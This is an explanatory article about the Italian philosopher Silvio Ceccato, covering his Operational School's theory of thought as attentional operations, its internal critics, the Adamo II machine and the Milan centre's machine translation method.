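# Silvio Ceccato: from philosophy and music to Italian cybernetics

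## Who was Silvio Ceccato, and what led him from music to the study of the mind?

Silvio Ceccato (25 January 1914 – 2 December 1997) was an Italian philosopher and linguist who had trained as a composer. He tried to describe thinking as a series of operations exact enough for a machine to repeat. He led a group that called itself the Italian Operational School (Scuola Operativa Italiana), built a machine to demonstrate its ideas, and brought cybernetics to the attention of the Italian public.

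### What cybernetics meant

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the word in 1947, from the Greek for "helmsman". Nebbia (2000), a teacher at Bari, where Ceccato gave seminars in 1964, explains the idea with everyday examples in the memoir *Silvio Ceccato (1914-1997)*. When a hand touches something hot, the brain makes it pull away. When wind pushes a ship off course, the pilot corrects with the rudder. When the water in a boiler gets too hot, the heat expands an electrical contact, which cuts off the heating.

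In each case the system detects how far things are from a wanted state and acts to reduce the gap, and the result of the action comes back as new information. Engineers call this return of information feedback. Ernst von Glasersfeld worked for Ceccato as a young man and later became a theorist of knowledge. Following the control theorist Bill Powers, he pointed out in *Why I Consider Myself a Cybernetician* (1992) that there are always two ways to close the gap, which are to change the world until it matches the target or to change the target. Someone in a cold room can turn up the heating or decide that 17 degrees is warm enough.

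Wiener's definition deliberately pairs the animal with the machine, because the same account of control fits both, whatever they are made of. Early cyberneticians therefore liked to build artificial animals. Lima (2022), in *Dino Buzzati Interpreter of Silvio Ceccato*, lists Wiener's "moth" and "bed bug", which moved towards light or away from it, and the mechanical rat that the engineer Claude Shannon used to show a machine solving a maze.

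Ceccato had little interest in such creatures. According to Lima, he found Wiener's approach mechanistic, thought it reduced the field to biology, and relabelled it "bionics". He called his own subject the "cybernetics of the mind", or "logonica". He thought its proper object was the mind, not the brain, and its purpose was to build a model of the mind. This is much narrower than Wiener's definition and leaves out most of what other people in the 1950s called cybernetics.

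### Family and money

Ceccato was born in Montecchio Maggiore, a town near Vicenza in north-eastern Italy. Nebbia says he came from the family that manufactured pumps and compressors, and Valtellina (2023), in *Tipi strani 2. La Scuola Operativa Italiana e l’ontologia dello sporco*, also calls him the son of an important industrial family.

Massignani's history of the firm, *La Ceccato S.p.A* (2002), however, places the family among the professions and the civil service, not among the industrialists. Pietro Ceccato, who founded the company in 1938, was the grandson of a Vicenza notary. His father ran a pharmacy near the cathedral of Montecchio, and an uncle became prefect of Padua. Pietro, born in 1905, was a pharmacy graduate and former motorcycle racing champion, and relatives thought him mad for preferring engines to the pharmacy. He started the company with a modest 250,000 lire. It grew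 to 750 workers by 1956 and came to lead the Italian market in service stations and compressors.

Nebbia does not say how Silvio was related to Pietro. Silvio was about 24 when the company began, so its profits cannot have paid for his schooling. If the company supported him, it did so later, while he was editing journals and doing research that no university had commissioned.

Ceccato had money of his own, and it mattered, though where it came from is less clear. Nebbia counts his economic independence among the things that academics never forgave him. Ceccato credited his parents. In the dedication of *Cibernetica per tutti* ("Cybernetics for Everyone"), whose first volume came out in 1968, he thanked their memory for "so much freedom" and wrote that the thinking in the book had paid no tolls to the administrators of philosophy and science.

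### Law, letters and the Conservatory

Accounts of Ceccato's university education differ. Nebbia says he had a degree in letters and a diploma in composition. Valtellina says he studied cello, composition and law. Lima says he studied composition at the Giuseppe Verdi Conservatory in Milan and "briefly" embarked on a law degree.

None of the three cites a university record, so the question of his degree remains open, but their statements are less contradictory than they look. Lima and Valtellina indicate that he enrolled in law, but neither writes that he finished. Only Nebbia, who knew him and wrote within three years of his death, names a completed degree, in letters. He may well have dropped law and graduated in letters, which would fit Lima's "briefly", though none of them says this. His musical training is not in dispute.

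In a 1964 passage, Ceccato described what he took from his years with music. Beltrame (2020), a pupil who encountered Ceccato's approach at the end of the 1950s, reproduces it in the essay *Il mentale in una mente che cambia*. Ceccato wrote that music had accustomed him to analysing things in time and in several simultaneous voices. It had also kept him in daily contact with a language tied, more consciously than any other, to operations, meaning activities that a person performs.

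Ceccato based his argument on a comparison between musical notation and speech. People learn to speak in childhood, and speech began early in human history, so nobody remembers what its words were first tied to. A speaker also produces only one sound at a time. Musical notation belongs to what he called the age of reason. It starts as writing, serves instruments as well as voices, and has to represent many parts sounding together. Most importantly, for the performer, a score's symbols stand only for actions, such as producing a sound, joining or separating notes, or using the pedal. Ordinary words, unlike a score, seem to stand for finished objects that the mind passively contemplates. Ceccato came to think that this impression was false.

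He wrote this at fifty, with his theory largely complete, and may have tidied up his youth in retrospect. But the musical habit shows in his technical work well before 1964. *Suggestions for Mechanical Translation* (Ceccato and Maretti, 1956), a talk given in London in 1955, uses "rough musical writing" to show the structure of language, because a word such as "cats" names an animal and a plural at the same moment, as two notes sound in a chord. Enrico Maretti was the engineer with whom Ceccato built his machine. Four years after the London talk, in his part of *Classifications, Rules, and Code of an Operational Grammar for Mechanical Translation* (Albani, Ceccato and Maretti, 1961), Ceccato compared the basic unit of thought to a pattern in counterpoint, with two notes set against one.

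Lima gives a different motive. Citing an earlier writer, Forleo, she reports that Ceccato turned to cybernetics to explore the scientific origins of his synaesthesia, a condition in which one sense triggers another, so that a person may see colours on hearing notes. The dates are a problem for this explanation of why he took up cybernetics in particular. By his own reckoning, Ceccato was already investigating the mind in 1938 or 1939, and the word "cybernetics" did not exist until 1947. At most, synaesthesia might explain his first interest in perception, though the 1964 passage credits music.

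### How the school formed

The Italian Operational School has three possible starting dates: 1938, 1939 and 1952. The first two come from Ceccato. In the London talk, he and Maretti mentioned "almost ten years of trials and errors (from 1938 to 1948)". In Cleveland in 1959, he told a conference that "some Italian research students" had begun a study of human intellectual activities in 1939. The students are not named in either remark. The one-year discrepancy is not very surprising, since both remarks recall the start of an inquiry some twenty years earlier.

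The surviving writings fit a start around then. His collected early papers, which he published in two volumes as *Un tecnico fra i filosofi* ("A Technician among the Philosophers"), begin in 1940. Beltrame notes that Ceccato described his work in these years as encountering philosophy and then abandoning it. He read through what Western philosophers had written about knowledge and concluded that they had gone wrong at the first step.

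The London talk dates the end of the trials and errors to 1948. By then, the group had become convinced, from analysing words such as "part" and "whole", that some words name activities rather than things. In a text of 1948–49, Ceccato summed up his whole programme as *farsi consapevoli del proprio operare* ("to become aware of one's own operating").

According to Lima, Ceccato founded the school in 1952 with Vittorio Somenzi and Giuseppe Vaccarino, on the model of Nicolas Bourbaki, the invented name under which a collective of mathematicians in Paris published. Beltrame specifies that Ceccato presented the approach in Paris that year under the name "Italian Operational School". The bulletin of the French philosophical society published his paper on the school and its break with the older tradition about knowledge. He explained in Cleveland that the researchers chose the name because they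 proposed to study thought and its contents in terms of operations.

So the research began in 1938–39, and a working group acquired a public name in 1952. The partnership began between those dates. Braffort (2004), in *Old and new radical constructivism*, dates Ceccato's first meeting with Somenzi to 1946, which means that Somenzi, at least, was not among the students of 1939. Paul Braffort, a French computer scientist and poet, became Ceccato's friend in 1956, so his account of the 1940s relies on what others told him.

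After that meeting, by Braffort's account, Ceccato discovered Wiener and the British cyberneticians Ross Ashby and Grey Walter. He also read two earlier writers, La Mettrie, the eighteenth-century physician who described man as a machine, and the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler. Ceccato had already been studying the mind for most of a decade, but through cybernetics he found others working on similar questions, and perhaps the idea that one could test a description of the mind by building it.

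The founders had varied backgrounds. Somenzi had fought in the Resistance and later taught philosophy of science in Rome. Vaccarino, a Sicilian, had trained as a chemist and, according to Valtellina, always preferred semantics, the study of meaning, to cybernetics. Ferruccio Rossi-Landi, a philosopher of language, belonged to the group until the mid-1950s.

According to Cultural Cartography's short biographical note *Silvio Ceccato*, von Glasersfeld drove from Ireland to Italy across a continent wrecked by war, met Ceccato by accident, and went to work for him, partly without pay. Glanville (2021) says von Glasersfeld began this work, as a translator, in 1947, and calls Ceccato "the father of Italian cybernetics". Von Glasersfeld, who had grown up among several languages, later said that the meeting had changed his life.

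### *Sigma* and *Methodos*

The group's journals predate its name. Ceccato edited *Sigma* from 1946 to 1948 and then *Methodos*, which first appeared in 1949. Lima describes both as academic journals devoted to logic. Valtellina says Ceccato founded *Methodos* with Vaccarino and Somenzi, and calls it a journal of operational epistemology, a theory of knowledge based on what people do when they know something. Valtellina dates its closure to 1964, and Lima to 1965.

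Both descriptions of the journal's subject are probably right, for different contents or different years. By the 1960s *Methodos* certainly published the school's own technical work. One example is von Glasersfeld's (1962) article in English, *First Draft of an English Input Procedure for Mechanical Translation*, which opens with the school's findings about language and applies them to preparing English sentences for a translating machine. Few established journals of philosophy or linguistics would have known how to judge it, but Ceccato had his own journal and did not need their approval. Felice Accame, one of Ceccato's closest collaborators, and the linguist Carlo Oliva later edited a selection from the journal, *Methodos. Un'antologia* (Accame and Oliva, 2009).

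### Dingler, Queneau and the route to Hermann

Others had explained concepts by operations before Ceccato. The American physicist Percy Bridgman argued in the 1920s that a concept in physics means only the operations used to measure it, so "length" is what one does with a ruler. The German philosopher Hugo Dingler grounded geometry and physics in the practical procedures for making and using instruments. Ceccato cited both, and Cultural Cartography records an extensive correspondence between him and Dingler. Valtellina treats the two men as the background to the school and adds that its members dwelt on their limits. The most obvious difference is that Bridgman started from laboratory operations, whereas Ceccato looked for the operations of attention and thought behind any word, including "and" and "plural".

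The novelist Raymond Queneau, who had a strong taste for mathematics, helped Ceccato get into French publishing. Braffort relates that in 1951 the mathematician and writer François Le Lionnais introduced Queneau to Freymann, the Mexican owner of the Paris scientific publisher Hermann. Queneau also came to know Ceccato, and he and Somenzi helped persuade Freymann to take on what Braffort calls Ceccato's "very unusual work". Braffort was not present, but he cites Queneau's published journals for the connection. Cultural Cartography calls Queneau Ceccato's "first French editor", but "go-between" seems more accurate if the book came out under Freymann's imprint.

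Freymann was a good man to approach. According to Braffort, he was a follower of Gandhi who had left Tibet and settled in Paris to publish books that no other publisher would take. His series *Actualités scientifiques et industrielles* was nevertheless distinguished. Wiener's *Cybernetics* had appeared in it as number 1053, and Hermann also published the treatise of Bourbaki, the group on which the Italian school is supposed to have modelled itself.

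Ceccato's book, *Il linguaggio con la tabella di Ceccatieff* ("Language and the Table of Ceccatieff"), became number 1135 in 1951, with von Glasersfeld's English translation alongside the Italian. In it, Ceccato tried to build up the contents of the mind from a small set of elementary activities. Queneau went on recommending the book. Braffort bought a copy on his advice in 1952, was fascinated, and sought out Ceccato four years later at a cybernetics congress in Belgium.

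The book and the Paris presentation gave Ceccato a hearing among philosophers, which he used to tell them to stop philosophising. One of his papers for the international congress of philosophy published in 1953 was titled "Comment ne pas philosopher" ("How not to philosophise"). By his own account, the school turned to designing machines from 1954.

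## What did the Italian Operational School teach about thought?

Ceccato taught that everything people think about, from a colour to the notion of a cause, results from operations they perform themselves, mostly with their attention.

### The mirror in the head

According to Ceccato, philosophers have treated the contents of thought as ready-made objects and the knower as someone who passively receives copies of them. Ceccato and Maretti traced this view to Greek thinkers such as Empedocles and Democritus, who supposed that particles or images travel from things to observers.

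Ceccato (1962), in *Automatic Translation of Languages*, raised two objections to the idea that thought is a copy of things in the head. First, we can call something a reflection when we can look at both the object and the mirror, but nobody can compare an object with its copy in the head. Second, the copy of a stone cannot be made of stone, because the head is already full of its own anatomy. Philosophers therefore describe the copy by what it lacks, saying that a surface is a volume without depth, a line is a surface without width, and a point has no parts. A list of missing properties gives an engineer nothing to build and a physiologist nothing to look for in the brain.

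Ceccato also tried to explain how the mistake arose. For thousands of years people studied relations between things they had already perceived, such as fire and water. When they became curious about perception itself, they used the same method and looked for a relation between a sound and the hearer's body, both of which they had also already perceived. Grammar made this easier. Water exists before someone heats it, but a hole exists only after someone digs it. Ceccato thought that seeing was like digging a hole and that philosophers had treated it like heating water.

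### The cup

In their 1955 London talk, Ceccato and Maretti used a cup as their main example. The cup is a "part" when somebody relates it to a coffee service and a "whole" when they relate it to its handle. The cup hasn't physically changed, so the two words cannot name its physical properties. Ceccato concluded that they name something the thinker does. He later added that a fingernail can count as the beginning of a finger or as its end.

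The example shows that being a part depends on what one compares a thing with, but it is less clear that it shows a mental operation. A handle seems to be part of a cup even when nobody is thinking about either, so an opponent can say that "part" names a relation in the world. Ceccato answered that relations are a problem for the mirror theory too, since it is hard to see how the mind could receive a copy of space or time. That answer works against someone who believes in mental copies, but not against someone who believes in relations without believing in copies.

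After breaking some words down into operations, Ceccato thought it "reasonable to try" the same with all words, including the names of physical things.

### Four activities

In Cleveland in 1959, in his part of the paper by Albani and colleagues, Ceccato reduced everything people think about to four activities.

*Differentiation* is a change of state in an organ, as when cells in the retina pass from rest to excitation. It gives light and dark, hot and cold, noise and silence. Reversing the order of the two states gives the opposite quality. Ceccato had introduced these paired opposites in his 1951 book, *Language and the Table of Ceccatieff*. He did not regard them as sensations. To get from "hot" to "a sensation of heat", a person has to add the notion of a subject who feels it, which they may or may not do.

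*Figuration* produces shapes by moving a differentiation from place to place. Someone who runs a hand along a table keeps separating hard wood from yielding air, and the movement traces the table's outline. Ceccato distinguished perceiving from imagining by the order of differentiation and figuration. In perception, differentiation comes first, and the figure has to follow the boundary that differentiation creates. In imagining, which he called representation, the figure comes first and is free. He used this to explain why seeing feels constrained and imagining does not.

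*Categorization* combines states of attention into mental categories, such as "cause", "number" or "plural". *Correlation* arranges the results of the other activities in a particular order in time. Ceccato counted only correlation as thinking, with the other activities supplying its material.

### Building categories out of attention

The unit of categorization is a single state of attention. If someone says "Look!", the listener becomes alert but has nothing to attend to yet. If the speaker then adds "There!", the listener's attention focuses. The first state lasts while the second joins it, and together they make the simplest category, "thing" or "something".

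Ceccato wrote such combinations as sums in which the order matters, unlike in arithmetic. Brackets mark states that the person combines before adding them to the rest, and a 2 stands for a ready-made "something".

| Category | Formula | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Thing | 1 + 1 | Adds a second state of attention to the first |
| Object | 1 + (1 + 1) | Attends, then forms a something |
| Subject | (1 + 1) + 1 | Forms a something, then attends |
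| Singular | 1 + 2 + 1 | Attends, forms a something, attends |
| Plural | 2 + 1 + 2 | Forms a something, attends, forms a something |

His best illustration, from 1962, is gunfire. A person can hear the same noise as one "volley" or several "shots". Someone who hears a volley starts out detached, focuses on the noise, and becomes detached again while the noise goes on (1 + 2 + 1). Someone who hears shots focuses, lets go, and focuses again (2 + 1 + 2).

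The arithmetic has a puzzle in it. Ceccato wrote that four states allow nine combinations, at least half of which have no name or use. But there are eleven ways of bracketing four items in a fixed order:

- one has no inner brackets;
- three contain a single pair;
- one contains two pairs;
- two contain a plain group of three;
- four contain a group of three that itself contains a pair.

Nine is correct if an inner bracket may hold only two elements, because this excludes 1 + (1 + 1 + 1) and (1 + 1 + 1) + 1. Ceccato never stated that rule, but he came close when he remarked that "two states of attention can be resumed as one element". Taken literally, the remark allows brackets only around pairs of single states, which would leave five combinations instead of nine. He most likely meant two *elements*, either of which may already be a combination.

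The rule changed. Beltrame reproduces a notation that Ceccato published in 1967, in which every operation joins exactly two items. It gives two structures for three states, while the 1959 paper gave three structures. The grouping 1 + 2 + 1 would need another pair of brackets to fit the notation. Vaccarino, the co-founder who worked longest on the categories, let memory hold two or three items together, which would give ten groupings of Ceccato's four states. These differences matter more than they would in most theories of the mind, because Ceccato's was supposed to be exact enough for an engineer to build from.

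### Correlation and the musical model

A correlation joins two items, the first and second *correlatum*, through a third, the *correlator*. The correlator is always a mental category, while the other two can be anything. Their timing makes the three into a thought. To think "Mario with Luigi", a person thinks of Mario, keeps him in mind while adding "with", and then keeps "with" in mind while Luigi takes Mario's place.

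| Interval | Mario (first correlatum) | with (correlator) | Luigi (second correlatum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0 to t1 | begins | | |
| t1 to t2 | continues | begins | |
| t2 to t3 | | continues | begins |

This is Ceccato's counterpoint pattern, in which "with" is held like a long note, and it is why he called thought polyphonic. The listener has to reconstruct the overlaps from words that arrive one at a time.

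The correlator also has its own content. Ceccato and Zonta (1961), in *Human Translation and Translation by Machine*, described the operations behind several small words. "With" separates two things that first occurred together, and "of" unites two that first occurred apart. "And" keeps attention on both things, while "or" shifts it between them. So someone who thinks "Mario with Luigi" starts from the pair, perhaps seeing them arrive together, and then separates them, while someone who thinks "Mario and Luigi" starts from two separate people. Ceccato later made the same contrast between a bottle *with* a cork, which one sees as a single thing, and a bottle *and* a cork.

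To express a correlation, a sentence has to give the listener at least five indications. The first three identify the items, here Mario, Luigi and "with". The fourth identifies which item is the correlator. This is needed because a word like "and" can also be one of the things joined, as in Ceccato's example "And and or are relations", where the second "and" joins the first to "or". The fifth gives the place of one of the remaining two items, and the last place follows by elimination. English speakers mostly convey these roles by word order, so "Luigi with Mario" is a different thought, while Latin speakers relied more on word endings. In "John runs", two words carry all five indications.

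Correlations can fit inside one another. In "Mario and Luigi run", "Mario and Luigi" is itself a correlation and also the first correlatum of a larger one. Adults think in nets containing dozens of correlations. In 1970 Ceccato estimated that a net lasts at most about five to seven seconds. Memory then condenses it into a single element lasting about a second, which speakers usually mark with a pronoun. "They" can then stand for Mario and Luigi together with all the information about them in the previous sentence.

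Anyone who hears "fish and..." waits for the rest, as though a structure had opened and not closed. This fits the account well, but it does not prove that thought has this shape, because a listener who simply knows that English requires something after "and" would wait too.

### What supports the formulas?

Ceccato's main evidence was introspection. In 1948–49 he proposed checking it by having the analyst perform the operations he had identified and see whether they produced the thing he had set out to analyse. But the same analyst judges the result, also by introspection.

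Beltrame compares this with debugging. A programmer can run a program one step at a time, watch what happens, and then run it again unchanged. But people remember, so each attempt at an analysis influences the next, and a convincing answer becomes a habit. Beltrame, who practised the technique for years, found that errors were very hard to correct immediately and that one had to return to the same case after a fairly long interval.

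Ceccato made such an error himself. In 1959 he maintained that a person who thinks of light, even in full daylight, must represent darkness for a split second. He withdrew this in 1966, in the second volume of *Un tecnico fra i filosofi*. He had looked at the moment before a quality appears, found no light there, and taken this for darkness, when there was only waiting attention. He gave up differentiation as a basic activity and replaced it with attention applied to the working of other organs. His new comparison was a phonograph, in which the record supplies what there is to hear and the arm determines where and for how long the needle touches it. He deserves credit for publishing the correction, but he justified it by further reflection and a second look inward, the same method that had led him to the mistake.

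Language provides evidence that other people can check. Any English speaker can confirm that "volley" and "shots" may describe the same noise, which is a reason to think that number is not simply in the sound. This example does not, however, favour 1 + 2 + 1 over some other formula. Ceccato later estimated that units of attention last roughly a tenth of a second to a second and a half, a claim that a laboratory could examine. If the plural takes five states and the singular four, for instance, one might expect the plural to take longer. Ceccato argued from examples rather than experiments. Even his preference for a single pulsating organ of attention over many interchangeable ones rested on its convenience as an explanation of why consciousness is unified.

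The school's own analysts also disagreed. Vaccarino built his categories from moments of active and interrupted attention. Ceccato objected that the bodily counterpart of absent attention is a flat electroencephalogram, not inattention. In *Basic mental operations which make up mental categories*, Benedetti (2005) wrote that the school's methods and results conflict on the categories, unlike in its other fields of research, and proposed a new set of elementary operations. It is hard to trust any one report when trained observers find different structures in the same act.

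The general idea that attention builds experience is easier to defend than the formulas. In *Attention and working memory*, Marchetti (2014) argues that these two mechanisms construct people's experience of time, including their ability to relive past events. The argument doesn't depend on any particular sum of states, but it isn't independent support, because Marchetti had earlier drawn on the school's research for a book on aesthetics.

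### The objections of Accame and Beltrame

The most searching criticism came from inside the school, and much of it concerns the plus sign. For 1 + 1 to make a "thing", the first state of attention has to last until the second arrives. But Ceccato also held that whatever attention produces disappears as soon as attention moves on. To address this, he proposed a function of memory that he called "continuation of presence". Beltrame objects that this names the desired result without explaining how it comes about, and requires something to be present when, according to the theory, it is absent.

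Ceccato had tried to illustrate the idea with a piano. He said that if you hold down a key and put another finger on top of the first, you will feel a second, equal sound join the one already there. Beltrame replies with the example of two horns. The second player can overlap the first because the players time their notes to each other, but Ceccato's states of attention have no such connection.

Felice Accame pressed the same point. According to Beltrame, in *La connessione nel mentale*, Accame repeatedly asked Ceccato and Vaccarino how things that do not interact can be related, and apparently never got an answer. Accame concluded that their functions of memory were irreducibly metaphorical, which was Ceccato's own complaint about the philosophers. He also thought that correlation got the order wrong, because Ceccato treated the items he joined as finished results without first identifying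 the operations that had produced them.

Beltrame sees a chemical analogy behind all this, from the *Table of Ceccatieff* onwards. Ceccato borrowed the idea of atoms that can occur several times in a compound, but left out the bonds. As a result, Vaccarino's definition of a theory as a "collective of laws" omits how the laws depend on one another. Beltrame remarks that the same method would define an organism as a collection of organs.

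Ceccato acknowledged in 1964 that the different orders of operation influence each other in impressively complex ways, and that studying this would take great patience. He deliberately set it aside, along with learning. Beltrame's *Sul modello per l'attività mentale proposto dalla Scuola Operativa Italiana* returns to the piano to explain what is missing. After one note the instrument stays silent until somebody plays another, so a full account of piano music has to include the player. Ceccato gave the player's role to memory, as a "propulsive" force. But if memory also consists of separate operations, something must drive those too, and so on without end. The theory can therefore describe a completed thought but gives little help in predicting the next one.

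The school's general reply to the charge of vagueness was to build what it described. Ceccato called construction, or even an engineer's design, the "surest test" that a description contains no hidden metaphors or contradictions. He was right that building is a hard discipline for a philosopher. But a working machine shows only that its designer's instructions were definite, not that people follow the same ones. Ceccato and Zonta made this point against their rivals, arguing that a machine that looks up stored answers to sums gives correct results but should not be said to calculate. Beltrame adds that the designers of Adamo II, the school's demonstration machine, had fixed its chain of operations in advance, so it could not show how one operation leads to another.

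Translation was to be a tougher test of the school's theory of the mind, and Ceccato named in advance a practical failure that would count against it, as few philosophers of mind have done. He wrote in 1962 that if translation by his method had essential shortcomings, or could not go on improving indefinitely, the school would have to take this as evidence that its theory was inadequate.

### What von Glasersfeld kept and changed

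The theory had its widest influence through Ernst von Glasersfeld, who farmed in Ireland before working for Ceccato, according to The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Ernst von Glasersfeld*. He later developed radical constructivism, the view that people build their own knowledge and can judge it only by how well it works, not by comparing it with reality.

Glasersfeld's early work followed Ceccato closely. In February 1961, at Ceccato's suggestion, he was invited to a seminar in Brussels, where he presented a paper on analysing meaning in terms of operations. Decades later, his host introduced the text in *Ernst Glasersfeld's First Scientific Paper* and stressed that it was faithful to Ceccato's project.

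Von Glasersfeld, who worked with Ceccato for "some fifteen years", later described how Ceccato had turned Bridgman's operational definitions into a whole system of mental operations, in which a pulsating attention separates and relates the raw material of the senses. The result was a model of a thinking organism that builds the world it experiences. Von Glasersfeld kept the role of attention and the central claim that the mind makes its objects and does not copy them. He applied attentional analysis to "unity", "plurality" and "number", and Benedetti (2011) judged the results better than those of other approaches.

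Von Glasersfeld changed the account of what knowledge is for. In an interview with Pitasi (2002), he credited the Swiss developmental psychologist Jean Piaget with combining the construction of knowledge with Darwin's idea of adaptation. On this view, knowledge fits reality much as an organism fits its surroundings. People learn what they can do in reality but do not find out what it is like. Ceccato had set learning aside, and Beltrame notes that nobody else in the school's literature took an interest in Piaget.

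Von Glasersfeld's view of meaning also changed. In *Human Translation and Translation by Machine II*, von Glasersfeld, Perschke and Samet (1961) called it indispensable to assume that words have determinate and relatively constant meanings. Forty years later he told Pitasi that only signals pass between people, that each listener interprets them from his or her own experience, and that a speaker can never be sure what the listener has understood. His childhood among several languages may have made this conclusion easier to reach. He also observed that the school's analysis of a word in one language hardly ever matched a word in another exactly, although the dozen or so basic elements were supposed to be the same.

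Von Glasersfeld's statements differ on how much he owed to Ceccato. When Pitasi asked him about the foundations of constructivism, he named Vico, Berkeley, Kant and Piaget, and mentioned Ceccato only later, in connection with Italy. He had read Vico in a Dublin library because Joyce had based *Finnegans Wake* on him, so some of his ideas had a source other than Ceccato. But *Ernst von Glasersfeld and the Italian Operative School* records that he readily acknowledged Ceccato and still called him "the Master".

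Beltrame does not think von Glasersfeld escaped the school's difficulties. In radical constructivism, the environment matters only in determining whether an idea works for the person who holds it. Beltrame (2016) objects in *Sul costruttivismo radicale di Ernst von Glaserfeld* that this leaves out the changes that physical contact with the world makes in the body, whatever the person is thinking.

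## What did Ceccato build and direct in Milan?

Ceccato showed Adamo II in Milan in 1956 and then directed a research centre at the city's university. The centre worked mainly on machine translation. Ceccato also planned a second machine that would look at objects and describe them.

### Adamo II

Enrico Maretti engineered Adamo II ("Adam the Second") to carry out operations that the school had identified by analysing thought. Finmeccanica, Italy's state-owned engineering company, funded the machine, and Lima credits Leonardo Sinisgalli with obtaining the money. Sinisgalli, an engineer turned poet, edited Finmeccanica's magazine, *Civiltà delle macchine* ("Civilisation of Machines"), and chose the machine's name. In 1956 he published work by Ceccato on teaching grammar to machines and by Maretti on Adamo II.

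Ceccato said in Cleveland that the showing took place in 1956, at an automation exhibition in Milan. Nebbia, writing in 2000, puts it in April 1957, but he probably misremembered the year. The novelist Dino Buzzati had already reported on a little thinking machine "built by two Italians" in a newspaper article of 17 March 1956, which Lima lists.

That October, Heberden (1956), in *Teaching the Machine Grammar*, named everything that Adamo II could do. Sorted by subject, the operations were:

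| Subject | Operations |
|---|---|
| Things and their roles | something, subject, object, concept, particular |
| Quantity | singular, plural, all, nothing |
| Connection and comparison | and, or, same, other, equal, different, comparison |
| Space, time and change | space, time, beginning, end, development, subject of a development, object of a development |

A "development" is something a person follows through time, such as an action a verb names. Heberden, a writer and translator, confused the school's work with operations research, the scientific management of people and equipment. The list is still probably reliable, because Heberden worked from the school's own notes and the total of 23 matches the number Ceccato gave in Cleveland.

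According to Lima, Adamo II used these operations to compose three philosophical sentences: Descartes's "Cogito ergo sum" ("I think, therefore I am"), Vico's "Verum et factum convertuntur" ("The true and the made are interchangeable") and Hegel's "Das Für-sich-sein im Anderssein ist der Prozess" (roughly, "Being-for-itself in otherness is the process"). Hegel's sentence suits the machine best because it is almost entirely about sameness, otherness and development. Neither "think" nor "true" is among the 23 operations, so Ceccato and Maretti must have built them from other operations or substituted something more general.

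Adamo II showed that 23 of the school's analyses were definite enough to build into a machine. But it had no senses, so it never had to classify a sound as one volley or several shots. In Cleveland, Ceccato described translation as a separate project, for which nobody had yet built a machine. Heberden, however, wrote that Adamo II could handle the relations between words in speech, which makes it sound like a translating machine. Nebbia calls the exhibit a "fragment of the brain" of Adamo II, perhaps because Ceccato had a larger machine in mind.

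The machine vanished on a train from Milan to Rome, where *Civiltà delle macchine* was going to store it. There was a rumour that the Vatican was responsible, but Ceccato thought someone had stolen it and sold it for scrap. Photographs and drawings survived, though Nebbia did not know where they were after Ceccato's death. Ceccato told the whole story in *Il perfetto filosofo* ("The Perfect Philosopher", 1988).

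### The Centre and its sponsors

Ceccato persuaded the University of Milan to set up the Centro di Cibernetica e di Attività Linguistiche (Centre for Cybernetics and Linguistic Activities). It probably opened between 1956, when he showed Adamo II in the school's name, and September 1959, when it already had a contract with the US Air Force. In July 1962, Ceccato told a NATO summer school in Venice that about fifteen people were working on the research and that the Centre belonged to both the university and Italy's National Research Council (Consiglio Nazionale delle Ricerche).

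The American money came through the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, named after Rome, New York. Nebbia attributes this interest to the Cold War, when the United States would pay heavily for a fast way to translate Russian into English. In July 1960 Ceccato went to Princeton for a meeting of researchers whose translation projects the American government was funding. His talk there, *Centro di Cibernetica di Milano Presentation* (Ceccato, 1960), introduced the Centre to them.

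Another sponsor was Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which had a large research centre at Ispra in Lombardy. Lima reports that Ispra had an IBM 7090 computer worth $3 million. Ceccato worked there, and his group wrote reports on meaning for Euratom and planned a model of observation and speech.

Most of the money was tied to contracts that specified the quantity of results the group had to produce. Ceccato acknowledged that this had forced compromises on the group, whose first aim was to understand how people translate.

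Von Glasersfeld left the Centre in the early 1960s to direct a separate language research group in Milan, also with American funding. The group moved to the University of Georgia in 1966.

### How the translation method worked

Ceccato began from the idea that languages are different ways of expressing thoughts that people build from the same operations. A machine should therefore not replace Russian words with English ones. It should work out the thought behind the Russian sentence, as a net of correlations, and then express that thought in English. In Cleveland, Albani and colleagues divided the job into five stages:

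1. The machine takes in a sentence and looks up each word in a dictionary, which supplies a table of codes for its meaning and grammar. From then on the machine works only with the codes. It splits some words, such as the Italian "colla" when it means "with the" and not "paste", and joins others, such as "has" and "been".
2. It builds the net by trying each new word with the earlier words and with the structures it has already made from them. Rules exclude bad combinations. "Between", for instance, needs a plural after it, so in "between the hill and the town" the machine cannot stop at "the hill".
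3. It alters the net where the two languages divide up a thought differently. Latin and Russian have no articles, for example, so a translation into English needs "a" or "the".
4. It finds the widest correlation, which contains all the others, and puts the stems of the output words in the order that the new language requires.
5. It gives the stems their endings.

Ceccato said that once the machine had built the net for a sentence, it could produce the sentence in any number of languages without changing the input stage. This would save a great deal of work, since a new language would not need a separate system for each language already covered. But the third stage needs rules for particular pairs of languages, which undermines the saving. For example, one of Maretti's rules adds a reflexive pronoun when the English verb "move" is translated into Italian, where a person "moves himself". More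 pairs would need more such rules.

The machine also needed information about the world. The Italian sentence "La carne mangia il lupo" literally means "The meat eats the wolf", but any Italian understands that the wolf is eating. Ceccato proposed to classify things as animate or inanimate, so that the machine could rule out meat as the eater. If a sheep replaces the meat, this classification no longer helps, and the machine also needs information about which animals eat meat. If a puppy replaces it, the machine needs information about what happens when tame animals meet wild ones.

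The group stored such knowledge in what it called the "notional sphere", a record of how things are related. It could include the fact that books have writers. In "I read a book and praise the writer", the machine would then choose "the writer" because "book" had already implied one.

Even this knowledge did not always settle the meaning. While preparing a report for Euratom, Ceccato and Zonta found that the Latin words for "thy will be done, as in heaven, so on earth" produced three different nets. A human translator might also hesitate but would choose one, and Ceccato and Zonta found it hard to write rules for that choice.

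### How much ran on a computer?

The 1959 vocabulary had about 500 stems, taken from *English through Pictures*, a language textbook by I. A. Richards and Christine Gibson. These stems produced roughly 2,000 word forms in English, 9,000 in Russian, 4,000 in Italian and 1,000 in Chinese. The group had distinguished 81 kinds of correlation for these words, in place of the ten or so parts of speech in traditional grammar.

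Enrico Albani wrote the program for an IBM 650 computer. It covered only the second stage, building the net. Albani assumed that somebody had already looked up, split and joined the words, and that each word came with all its codes. He limited the program to 98 particular correlations and each word to ten possible uses in a correlation. He set out its rules in detail but reported no run on a computer, so the Cleveland paper doesn't show that a working translator existed.

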